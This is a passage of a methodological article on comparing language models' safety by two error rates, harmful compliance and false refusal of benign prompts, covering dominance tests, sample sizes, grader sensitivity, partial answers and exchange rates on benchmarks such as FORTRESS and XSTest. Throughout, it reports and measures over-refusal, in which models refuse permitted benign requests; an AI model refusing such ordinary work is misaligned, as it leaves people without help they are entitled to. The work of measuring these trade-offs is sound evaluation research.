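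For the 325 FORTRESS pairs, the correction lowers the threshold from 2.5% to about 0.008% and makes every interval nearly twice as wide. Eleven of the 40 dominance verdicts remain. Five of these are against Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses 13.16% of benign prompts. Claude 4 Opus with thinking no longer dominates o3-mini, because their harm scores differ by 5.29, less than the corrected margin of about 8.8.

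Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The p-value for a dominance claim is the larger of the p-values for its two halves. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to every pair, including those the user might not have reported. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. That is often enough for a shortlist, where one mistake does little damage.

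A buyer can use the ordinary threshold to compare two models, even if the leaderboard lists 24 others, as long as they chose the pair beforehand and not because its gap looked impressive.

Some claims about harm categories need a multiple-testing correction and others don't. The claim that A is safer than B in all ten categories requires every test to pass, so by Berger's argument each test can use the ordinary threshold. However, if each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the chance that all ten do is 11%, and small categories lower it further. The claim that A is worse in some category, made after searching all ten, does need a correction. With a 5% threshold and no real differences, ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

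### How many prompts are enough?

Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of prompts needed for each half of the test. For one answer per prompt, it can be written as:

n = (1.96 + z)² × V / D²

For harmful prompts, D is the reduction the test should be able to detect. For benign prompts, D is the margin, if the two models' true rates of false refusal are equal. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a prompt. It equals the share of prompts on which the results differ, minus the square of the difference between the models' rates. z depends on the power, which is the chance that the test passes if the claim is true.

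Both halves of the test have to pass, so *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* multiplies their powers to get the overall power. If each half has 80% power, the overall power is only 64%. An overall power of 80% requires about 89% in each half (z = 1.25).

Suppose a developer expects a new model to cut harmful compliance from 4% to 2%, and expects the two models to differ on 4% of the harmful prompts. V is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, so the developer needs about 1,020 harmful prompts. For the benign prompts, suppose the false refusal rates are equal, the models differ on 4% of prompts, and the margin is one percentage point. The developer then needs about 4,120 benign prompts. With a margin of two points, about 1,030 are enough, because doubling the margin divides the required number by four.

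Many benchmarks are too small for a test like this. With XSTest's 250 safe questions and the same assumptions, the smallest usable margin is about four percentage points. OR-Bench has 80,000 benign prompts but fewer than 700 toxic ones. If the true harm rates of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B match their measured rates, a test would need between about 5,600 and 18,400 toxic prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that Qwen does better on harm alone, depending on how often the two models fail on the same prompts.

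## Does the verdict depend on the grader and the benchmark?

Even with enough prompts, a dominance verdict can depend on how the answers are graded. Röttger and colleagues graded the same XSTest answers by hand, by string matching and with GPT-4. String matching counts an answer as a refusal if it starts with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

The table compares GPT-4 with Llama 2 without its original system prompt. The verdicts are calculated from the published refusal rates. Each cell gives harmful compliance first and false refusals second.

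| Grading method | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 2 (%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, counting only full compliance as harmful | 0.5 and 6.4 | 0.0 and 14.0 | incomparable |
| By hand, counting partial refusals of unsafe prompts too | 2.5 and 6.4 | 2.5 and 14.0 | tie on harm, GPT-4 Pareto-dominates |
| String matching | 4.0 and 13.2 | 4.5 and 26.8 | GPT-4 safety-dominates |
| GPT-4 as grader, counting only full compliance as harmful | 12.0 and 6.4 | 27.0 and 12.4 | GPT-4 safety-dominates |

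The first verdict depends on the one unsafe question that GPT-4 answered. Two people labelled each answer, and they initially disagreed about roughly seven of GPT-4's 450 answers, so even careful hand grading could have given a different result. In the second row, partial refusals also count as failures. GPT-4 has four and Llama has five, which brings both models to five failures.

The ranking from hand grading holds under both automatic methods for false refusals but not for harm, although Röttger and colleagues say that both methods preserve it. With GPT-4 as grader, the harmful compliance rate is 12% for GPT-4 and 15% for Llama 2 with its system prompt. Under hand grading, the rates are 0.5% and 0%. The study's five model setups form ten pairs. By a count from the same results, safety dominance holds for one pair under hand grading, two under string matching and three with GPT-4 as grader.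 Only the dominance of GPT-4 over Mistral 7B with its safety prompt holds under all three.

### When grading errors change a verdict

Suppose a grader wrongly marks a share e of harmless answers as harmful and misses a share m of the harmful ones. If a model's true harmful compliance rate is h, its measured rate is:

h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × e = e + h × (1 − m − e)

If e and m are the same for models A and B, the measured difference between them is:

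(1 − m − e) × [h(B) − h(A)]

If the grader's error rates, m and e, are the same for both models and m + e is less than 1, the measured rates rank the two models correctly, apart from sampling error. Even a poor grader can therefore give the right verdict, but a grader whose error rates differ between the models can give the wrong one.

String matching overstates harmful compliance more for some models than for others because models phrase their refusals differently. It gives Llama 2 a harmful compliance rate of 4.5%, compared with 0% when labelled by hand, and gives Mistral with its safety prompt a rate of 33%, compared with 3.5%. It can also mistake an answer for a refusal. When someone asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and string matching counted the response as a refusal.

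Small changes to a grader's instructions can also change harm rates substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers under 12 versions of the instructions that all used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%.

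By a count from Zhang's results, 11 of the 15 pairs of models keep the same strict order under every version. Two more pairs tie to one decimal place under one version, and the other two reverse. Both reversals involve Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the grader.

The results are much less reliable if the two models' scores come from different versions. DeepSeek has a higher harm rate than Sonnet under each of the 12 versions, but DeepSeek's lowest rate (13.3%) is well below Sonnet's highest (21.9%). A reader who compares one figure from each of two studies could therefore get the order wrong, even if both studies used the same grader and the same answers. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't establish which version is most accurate.

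The type of harm also matters. In Zhang's results, the measured rate moved by as much as 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests but only 4.3 points for chemical and biological ones. A buyer worried about chemical or biological weapons would therefore have less reason to distrust the grader than one worried about copyright.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) varies the written safety policy that a grader applies. Rewording the policy moved 2.9% to 7.4% of items across the pass mark. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Changes this large could easily reverse a harm comparison between two models less than a percentage point apart.

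### Why harm is the weaker half of the verdict

Al Hasan and Biswas compared the labels from their two graders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The correlation was 0.990 for false refusals but 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's false refusal rates under the two graders were 8.61% and 8.71%, but its harmful compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%.

The correlation of 0.356 suggests that the graders differ in which models they rate as more harmful, not only in how strict they are. If one grader simply gave every model ten times the harm rate that the other did, the correlation between the models' rates would be 1 and no verdict would change.

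Al Hasan and Biswas trace the disagreements to answers that contain partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by help. A refusal is usually clear from the wording, but judging harm means deciding whether the content would help someone do damage. That requires knowledge of the subject and a view on how much help is acceptable.

Grader errors matter more when harm rates are low. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, it adds six or seven harmful answers on OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B have only about three harmful answers between them. When two models are this close, one mislabelled answer can create or remove a verdict.

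One of the two researchers checked 50 disagreements from XSTest by hand and agreed with Llama's label in 47 cases and with Qwen's in 41. Since these counts add up to 88, the researcher must have agreed with both graders in at least 38 cases, which is impossible if their labels truly conflicted. Their paper also reports perfect agreement between the graders on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to sample. One possible explanation is that the graders disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal or safe compliance, while the researcher judged only whether it was safe. Whatever the explanation, the check is weak evidence that Llama is the better grader, and it doesn't settle which grader is right about harm.

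*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) found a smaller gap in grader agreement between harmful and benign prompts. Three additional graders agreed with the main one on 85% to 91% of responses to harmful prompts, and with the main refusal detector on 94% to 95% of responses to benign prompts. Harm was again harder to grade, but changing the grader changed the harm rate of the paper's own method by less than a percentage point.

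*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of Bengali prompts, is the best evidence that graders can agree on harm. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded all 15,822 responses, and the harm rates they gave the models had a correlation of 0.989. About half of the responses were harmful. But in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, most harm rates are close to zero, so they depend largely on how the graders judge a few borderline answers. I would trust a single grader to order two models with harm rates of 20% and 60%, but not two with rates of 0.2% and 0.6%.

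### Answers that are partly helpful

A binary label works badly when a model gives part of what the user asked for, and some developers now train models to give such partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Older models learned to judge the request and then either answer or refuse, whereas the newer method trains models on judgments of their answers.

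In one example, a user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, trained in the older way, gave full specifications but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the first version but offered a checklist of questions for the manufacturer and a circuit template without numbers.

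The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a "safe completion" with only high-level guidance, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, its reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little.

GPT-5's reply to the ignition question starts with "Sorry", so a string matcher would count it as a refusal, but a grader that checks for useful content might count it as compliance. If the user runs firework displays, it isn't clear whether the reply should count as a false refusal.

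Researchers score partial answers inconsistently. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses an XSTest formula that counts a partial refusal of a safe prompt as an error. On FalseReject, another set of benign prompts, the same paper counts a safe partial answer as a success.

Counting partial refusals as refusals can change how large the difference between two models looks. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares its own safety training method with ordinary fine-tuning on OR-Bench's hard benign prompts. The UpSafe°C model fully refused 30.1% of them and the fine-tuned model 39.9%, a gap of almost ten points. If partial refusals also count, the rates are 39.8% and 40.9%, a gap of about one point. The partial refusals were nearly as long as the full answers, with a median of 2,227 characters against 2,787, so many users may have found them partly useful.

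On harmful prompts, partial help is more worrying. Weidener and colleagues sort responses into five levels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Nine frontier models in RefusalBench often hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts. They gave 540 partly compliant answers, and for about a third of those, the recorded reason for holding back was a safety concern. The answers range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject, and the study didn't measure how many were dangerous.

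How much a partial answer counts can change a dominance verdict. Let w be the harm of a partial answer as a fraction of the harm of a full one. On the dual-use prompts, the weighted harm rates of two of the nine models are:

- DeepSeek R1: 59.1 + 36.2w
- MiniMax M2.7: 64.7 + 19.1w

DeepSeek refused 0.4% of the benign prompts and MiniMax 6.0%. DeepSeek therefore safety-dominates MiniMax if w is below about a third. Above that, DeepSeek has the higher harm rate, so the two are incomparable.

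The tester doesn't always have to choose w. Each model's harm rate is linear in w, so if model A has the lower rate at w = 0 and at w = 1, it has the lower rate at every value in between. The same check works for partial refusals of benign prompts. On the hand-graded XSTest results, GPT-4 passes both checks against Mistral with its safety prompt. Its harm rate is lower whether partial answers count as full refusals (0.5% against 3.5%) or as full compliance (2.5% against 12.5%), and its false refusal rate is lower whether partial refusals are included or left out. The harm comparison assumes that a partial answer from one model is as harmful, on average, as one from the other.

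### Replacing the label with a harm score

With a graded harm score, the grader doesn't have to label each answer harmful or not. Each answer to a harmful prompt gets a score from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (the most harmful help), and g(A) is the average score of model A's answers. A then safety-dominates B if g(A) < g(B) and f(A) ≤ f(B). The proof that dominance has no cycles still holds, because it uses only the inequalities. The harmful compliance rate is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

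The cost guarantee also holds if the cost of an answer is proportional to its score. The scale then matters, because two reasonable scales could rank the same two models differently. The FORTRESS score counts yes-or-no questions about an answer, while Lee and colleagues give more weight to dangerous details in the Korean version.

Checking every severity level avoids choosing a scale. Suppose the levels are negligible, low, moderate and high. If A's share of answers at or above each level is no larger than B's, then A's average harm is no higher than B's on any scale that scores worse answers higher. This follows because the average is the sum of those shares, each multiplied by the increase in score from the level below. The check with w = 0 and w = 1 uses the same idea with only two steps.

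Ranking models by the severity of their unsafe answers can give a different result from ranking them by harm rate. In one of OpenAI's controlled comparisons, the model trained on safe completions gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity slightly more often than a model trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the extra unsafe answers were probably less severe. On biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

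They also replace the false refusal rate with a helpfulness score from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer. This score gives credit for partial help, but they average it only over answers graded safe, so two models' averages can be based on different prompts. That makes the scores unsuitable for a dominance test unless both models are scored on the same set.

Harm scores can also make an incompetent model look safe. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses StrongREJECT, which scores how useful an answer to a harmful request is, to test models trained by AI agents. The untrained base model refused 61% of the requests and scored 16.9, while the model trained by a Grok agent refused 63% and scored 34.4. The base model looked safer because its answers were seldom useful. Measuring false refusals wouldn't expose this either, since an incoherent answer to a benign question isn't a refusal.

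Turning a score into a yes-or-no label brings back the original problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) counts any answer that scores at least 3 out of 5 as harmful. Answers that are merely related to the harmful request and lack suitable warnings score a 3. A cutoff of 4 would exclude them and might change which model has the lower harm rate.

The choice of grader can even change whether a model appears to be getting safer or less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* followed a small Llama model through five rounds of training. Its harmfulness fell according to one grader, but its compliance with harmful requests rose according to another.

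### Dominance on every benchmark

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas includes four benchmarks, so it can show whether a verdict on one holds on the others. Each cell in the table gives harmful compliance and then false refusals. BOLD has no toxic prompts, so only its false refusal rates are meaningful.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 0.16 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 11.12 | 0.00 and 10.38 |
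| ToxiGen | 0.01 and 3.32 | 0.05 and 17.08 | 0.03 and 6.62 |
| XSTest | 0.00 and 0.44 | 0.00 and 4.22 | 0.00 and 9.78 |
| BOLD | none and 0.03 | none and 2.80 | none and 8.87 |

(The XSTest rates are all multiples of 1/450, so they seem to be shares of all 450 prompts instead of only the safe or unsafe ones. This makes every rate too low but doesn't change the order of the models.)

Qwen-2.5-7B Pareto-dominates Llama-3-8B on all four benchmarks and also safety-dominates it on OR-Bench and ToxiGen.

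Llama-2-7B safety-dominates Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench and ToxiGen, but Llama-3-8B Pareto-dominates Llama-2-7B on XSTest and BOLD. The conflict comes mostly from false refusals. Llama-2 is more likely to refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, as when it refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Llama-3 is more likely to refuse benign statements about demographic groups, which make up the safe half of ToxiGen. Neither model is more cautious in general, so someone who tested them on only one benchmark could have recommended either, depending on the benchmark.

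A stricter rule requires A to be no worse than B on both rates on every benchmark, and to have a lower harm rate on at least one. This is the per-category test with benchmarks in place of categories, and it gives a similar guarantee: if A passes, it is no worse than B overall, however much weight a buyer gives each benchmark. Requiring a lower harm rate on every benchmark would be unworkable, because models often tie at zero and BOLD can't measure harm.

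The stricter rule gives fewer verdicts. By a count from the audit's results, one model Pareto-dominates the other in 96 of the 231 pairs on OR-Bench alone. That falls to 62 pairs when the model must be no worse on all four benchmarks and better on at least one, and in 60 of those it also has less harm on at least one benchmark. The frontier grows from two models to six. Qwen-2.5-32B still dominates the most models, 15, but it no longer dominates Llama-3.3-70B or Yi-1.5-34B, which refuse fewer of ToxiGen's benign prompts.

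The rule's verdict still depends on which benchmarks the tester includes. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed tests with newly generated ones. Models moved an average of 2.65 places between the two rankings, and GPT-4o fell from third to tenth. XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation (−0.16) with scores on the new test of false refusals, so the two may measure different kinds of overcaution. As with harm categories, the tester should therefore choose the benchmarks before seeing any results.

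## What can be said about models the test cannot order?

The dominance test orders only 67 of the 325 pairs of models on the FORTRESS leaderboard. Choosing between the models in any of the other 258 pairs requires an added assumption, and some methods need much weaker assumptions than others. The comparisons here use the harm scores and false refusal rates that Knight and colleagues publish for 26 models, but the calculations are not theirs.

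### Reporting the frontier

The most cautious option is to report the frontier and stop. It contains eight models.

| Model | Harm score | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 |
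| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

A buyer can drop the other 18 models without deciding how bad a false refusal is, because at least one other model Pareto-dominates each of them. The frontier does not rank the eight that remain, although their harm scores range from 13 to 74. A buyer who uses only the frontier would have to choose among those eight on other grounds, such as price or speed.

A tiny difference can put a model on the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4 is there only because it refuses 5.04% of benign prompts while o1 refuses 5.05%. If the two rates were equal, o1 would dominate Claude Sonnet 4. With about 1,010 benign prompts, the gap is smaller than one refusal.

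Frontiers also go out of date. By October 2026, the best harm score on Scale Labs, the Scale AI site that hosts the leaderboard, was 5.78, less than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The model with that score is on the frontier, but the site doesn't give its false refusal rate, so readers can't tell which of the eight older models it dominates.

### Finding the rate at which a pair tips

Suppose one point of harm score is as bad as r points of false refusal. Call r the exchange rate. The cost of a model's errors, measured in points of false refusal, is then:

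r × harm score + false refusal rate

If one point of harm score counts as much as r points of false refusal, the weighted total is 16.01r + 7.42 for o3 and 12.96r + 21.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The totals are equal when r is about 4.5 (13.65 / 3.05), and o3 has the lower, and so better, total unless r is higher than that.

For any incomparable pair, the tipping rate is the gap in false refusals divided by the gap in harm. Calculating it requires no judgement about how bad either error is. The buyer still has to make that judgement, but only needs to decide whether r is above or below the tipping rate.

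In the earlier formula, r is pH divided by (1 − p)F, so it depends on both how common harmful prompts are and how bad each error is. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, r = 4.5 means an answer with the maximum harm score is as bad as about 440 false refusals. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the figure is about 4,500.

Some pairs that the dominance test cannot order are much easier to rank than others. Claude 4 Opus (thinking) and DeepSeek R1 have a tipping point of about 0.03. With one harmful prompt in 100, DeepSeek ranks higher only for someone who thinks a maximally harmful answer is less bad than three false refusals. Hardly anyone thinks that, so almost everyone would rank Claude higher.

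Tipping rates have sampling error too, and it can be large when two models have similar harm scores. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap in harm between o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.05 ± 3.56. At the top of that interval, the tipping rate falls to about 2.1. At the bottom, o3 both does less harm and refuses less, so it dominates and there is no tipping rate. The data therefore support only the loose claim that o3 has the lower weighted total of harm and refusals at any rate up to about 2.

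The tipping point also depends on the choice of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, it is 2.5 on the leaderboard and 2.2 in the original FORTRESS paper by Knight and colleagues, which used only the public prompts.

### Agreeing on a range

The intersection approach also works with exchange rates. People might agree, for instance, that the rate lies between 1 and 5. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) generalizes this idea to benchmarks that specify a family of weights and let users compare models under any weights in it.

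As with the minimum weight k, it is enough to compare two models' costs at the two ends of the range.

The table shows how many of the 325 FORTRESS pairs have a definite order under different ranges. The middle column applies when one prompt in 100 is harmful.

| Exchange rate | False refusals as bad as one maximally harmful answer | Pairs in a definite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more (dominance) | any number | 67 (21%) |
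| 0.1 or more | at least 10 | 156 (48%) |
| 0.5 or more | at least 50 | 284 (87%) |
| 1 or more | at least 99 | 311 (96%) |
| 1 to 5 | 99 to 495 | 312 (96%) |

Most of the disagreement the dominance test allows for comes from people who barely mind harmful answers. Requiring a rate of at least 0.1 more than doubles the number of ordered pairs, and requiring at least 1 leaves only 14 pairs unordered.

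Adding a maximum of 5 for the weight on harm relative to refusals lets the test order just one more pair. Claude Sonnet 4 has a slightly lower harm score than Claude 4 Opus (thinking) but refuses far more benign prompts, so it ranks higher only at weights above about 8, which the maximum excludes.

Eight of the 13 pairs that remain unordered for rates from 1 to 5 include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has the lowest harm score by a small margin and the highest false refusal rate by a large one, so its rank depends heavily on the rate chosen. Limiting the rate to this range also reduces the shortlist from the eight models on the frontier to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking), because o3 ranks above each of the other five throughout the range.

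A buyer who wants to deploy one of the 26 models on the leaderboard can reasonably accept a maximum r near 6. When r is above about 6.1, a program that refuses everything scores better than every one of those models. Anyone who holds such a high rate, and thinks the FORTRESS prompts resemble real use, should therefore deploy none of them. This also applies to people who say that no number of refusals is as bad as helping a terrorist.

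### Undominated, but never the cheapest

On FORTRESS, as on OR-Bench, some frontier models do not have the lowest total loss at any exchange rate between harmful answers and refusals of benign prompts. The table gives the model with the lowest loss at each rate.

| One point of harm score is worth | Cheapest model |
|---|---|
| more than 4.48 points of false refusal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 1.06 to 4.48 | o3 |
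| 0.50 to 1.06 | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) |
| 0.041 to 0.50 | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) |
| 0.020 to 0.041 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| less than 0.020 | DeepSeek R1 |

Two of the eight frontier models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, don't appear. The calculation for o1 needs only two rivals:

- o1 costs less than Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) only if r is below 0.19 / 1.32, or about 0.14.
- o1 costs less than Claude 4 Opus (thinking) only if r is above 3.16 / 5.38, or about 0.59.

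No rate meets both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 fails in the same way, because it does better than o1 only if r is below about 0.002, and better than Claude 4 Opus (thinking) only if r is above about 8.1.

A graph with harm on the horizontal axis and false refusals on the vertical axis makes the reason easier to see. Better models are closer to the bottom left corner. A string pulled tight around all the points encloses their convex hull. Each model at a corner on the hull's lower left side has the lowest weighted total of harm and false refusals at some rate of exchange between the two. The points for o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lie inside the hull, above the straight line between Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) and Claude 4 Opus (thinking).

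Points on that line correspond to mixtures of the two models. Suppose a company sends a random 90% of prompts to Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) and 10% to Claude 4 Opus (thinking). The expected harm score is 0.9 × 18.06 + 0.1 × 24.76 = 18.73, and the expected false refusal rate is 0.9 × 5.24 + 0.1 × 1.89, or about 4.9%. Both o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 have higher figures on both measures, so the mixture dominates them.

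Mixing is an option for a company that runs a large service, can afford two models and controls which one answers each request. It works less well if users can resend a harmful request until both models have answered and keep the more useful reply, because the mixture's harm score then understates the harm. Assigning each account to one model helps, but only until people open second accounts. Mixing is no use to a hospital that has approved only one model, or to a person with one subscription.

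A buyer who gives the two errors fixed weights has no reason to pick o1, even if they can't mix models. But if a contract requires a harm score of at most 20 and a false refusal rate of at most 5.1%, o1 is the only one of the 26 models that qualifies. Knight and colleagues single out o1 for its "more even trade-off" between risk and over-refusal, which is useful under hard limits like these.

### Averaging over all the complete rankings

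Another approach is to list every complete ranking that agrees with the dominance results (the linear extensions of the partial order) and average each model's position across them. This requires no exchange rate.

Take o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The only dominance result is that o3 dominates Haiku, so three rankings are possible:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3, Haiku
2. o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Haiku
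3. o3, Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The average positions are 1.33 for o3, 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.67 for Haiku. These averages give a complete order, which agrees with the dominance result.

The averaging gives each ranking equal weight, and nothing in the data justifies that. Someone who cares mostly about harm would give the first ranking nearly all the weight, while someone who mainly wants fewer refusals would favour the third. The method also ignores the size of the gaps between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still have an average position of 2 if it refused 90% of benign prompts instead of 21%.

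Like an ordinary average rank, this average can reverse the order of two models when others are added to the comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) dominates Llama 3.1 405B, and Claude 4 Opus (thinking) is incomparable with both. Among these three, Sonnet averages 1.33 and Opus 2. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick are added. Opus dominates both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dominates Maverick, and both added models are incomparable with Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Opus now averages 1.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet 2, which reverses their order.

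Reversals like this are common in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in HELM MMLU, a set of test results for 23 language models on 57 school and university subjects. It ranked the models by averaging their positions on accuracy, speed and answer length. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. On the world history test, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked.

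A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why better averaging doesn't solve this. Gordienko and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by treating each measure as a voter who ranks the models. With two error rates there are two voters. Suppose a rule uses only the order of the models on each rate, and for every possible pair of orders it:

- produces a complete ranking without cycles
- ranks A above B whenever A is better on both rates
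- decides between A and B without looking at any other model

If there are at least three models, such a rule must use one rate alone, either harm or false refusals, to order every pair of models that differ on that rate. Ranking models by their average position over linear extensions avoids this only by breaking the third condition. Ranking them by a weighted cost avoids it by using the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

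Gordienko and colleagues also identify cases where the conflict disappears. In these cases, the measures' rankings fit together in a regular pattern, so majority voting among the measures gives a ranking without cycles. This doesn't help with only two error rates, because the vote is tied whenever they disagree.

### Generalised stochastic dominance

Jansen and colleagues developed a method that uses the size of differences without requiring researchers to choose weights. It applies when researchers have tested models on several data sets, with several quality measures for each one.

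The method considers many utility functions, which are formulas that turn a set of quality scores into one number. Ordinary stochastic dominance ranks model A above model B only if A's average utility is at least as high as B's under every formula that assigns higher utility to better scores. Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) uses only some of those formulas. If one improvement is at least as large as another on every measure, the formula must increase utility at least as much for the first as for the second. GSD can order more pairs of models because the comparison has to hold under fewer formulas.

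The following made-up example has two models and two equally important benchmarks. Each cell gives the harmful compliance rate and then the false refusal rate.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% and 2% | 12% and 8% |
| Model B | 10% and 7% | 10% and 7% |

A is better on the first benchmark and worse on the second, so neither model dominates the other on both. Ordinary stochastic dominance doesn't order them either, because one possible formula gives a very low score to any result worse than 10% harm and 7% false refusals, and only A has such a result. GSD excludes that formula. On the first benchmark, A leads by 8 points on harm and 5 on false refusals, while on the second it trails by 2 points and 1 point. The lead is larger on both measures, so every permitted formula counts it at least as much as the deficit, and A dominates under GSD.

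In the group's first study, which compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets, ordinary stochastic dominance ordered two of the 28 pairs, while GSD found one classifier that dominated all the others. But when Jansen and colleagues allowed for the small number of data sets, the basic version of their test found only one significant pair, and that pair was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

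Evaluators can order more pairs of models by adding a threshold, which requires every permitted formula to give even small improvements at least a certain value. The threshold is an extra assumption, and two pairs stayed incomparable no matter how high it was.

Later work used the method to make shortlists. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy and computing time. All seven were on the Pareto front, but only three were on the GSD front, the set of classifiers that no other classifier GSD-dominates.

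Their Pareto front excludes a classifier only if a rival is better on every data set, whereas the FORTRESS frontier compares two overall averages. GSD without a threshold can't order any pair that is incomparable on those averages, because any weighted sum of the two error rates, with positive weights, is a permitted formula. If A GSD-dominates B, A's average cost is no higher than B's under any of those weightings, so by the cost theorem A is no worse on either average rate. GSD therefore can't order o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is stricter than dominance on average rates but less strict than requiring dominance on every benchmark.

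Its main advantage for safety tests is that it can handle measures whose levels have an order but no meaningful distances between them, such as severity from low to high. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) combined an automatic quality score with human ratings on a five-point scale to compare human-written text with the output of five methods for choosing a language model's next word. None of the five significantly outperformed the human text. The result was fragile, since it could withstand at most one unrepresentative prompt out of 50.

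### The case for a single score

A buyer usually has to choose one model, and a regulator who sets a minimum standard has to decide which models pass, so neither can leave incomparable pairs unranked for long. A long list of such pairs is also hard to explain to people without time to study it.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) argue that an aggregate measure is critical for interpreting and communicating results. They combine eight automatic metrics into one number for each answer, compare the models in pairs, and merge the results into a single ranking. The comparisons give extra weight to each model's worst answers. Flan-T5, an older Google model, comes close to last in these rankings, but it comes sixth under mean win rate, a common score based on how often a model beats the others. So people who agree that a single ranking is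 needed can still get very different rankings.

Several safety scores already combine separate results into a single number. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests for high-risk behaviours into a score from 0 to 100. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, uses a "refusal quality" score that is identical to Youden's J, which Weidener and colleagues use for protein-design prompts. Youden's J sets the exchange rate between the error rates on harmful and benign prompts at 1.

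Any score that rises when either error rate falls, as Youden's J does, agrees with the dominance test on every pair of models the test can order. On FORTRESS, all such scores order the same 67 pairs identically and can disagree only about the other 258. If a score ranks a dominated model above the one that dominates it, the score either includes something besides the two error rates or rises when one of them rises.

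The main objection is that a single score can hide its weights. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues call a choice based on a weighted sum "dubious" unless the weights are perfectly justified. That standard seems too strict for most of the FORTRESS table, where all rates of 1 or more order 311 of the 325 pairs the same way. It is more reasonable near the top, where the rate determines which model comes first.

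At a rate of 1, Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) has the lowest cost, 23.30, followed by o3 with 23.43. Further down, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 4 Opus (thinking) have costs of 26.63, 26.64 and 26.65. The harm scores alone have margins of error of about three points, so these differences are too small to justify preferring one model to another, and a ranking that listed only positions would not show how small they are.

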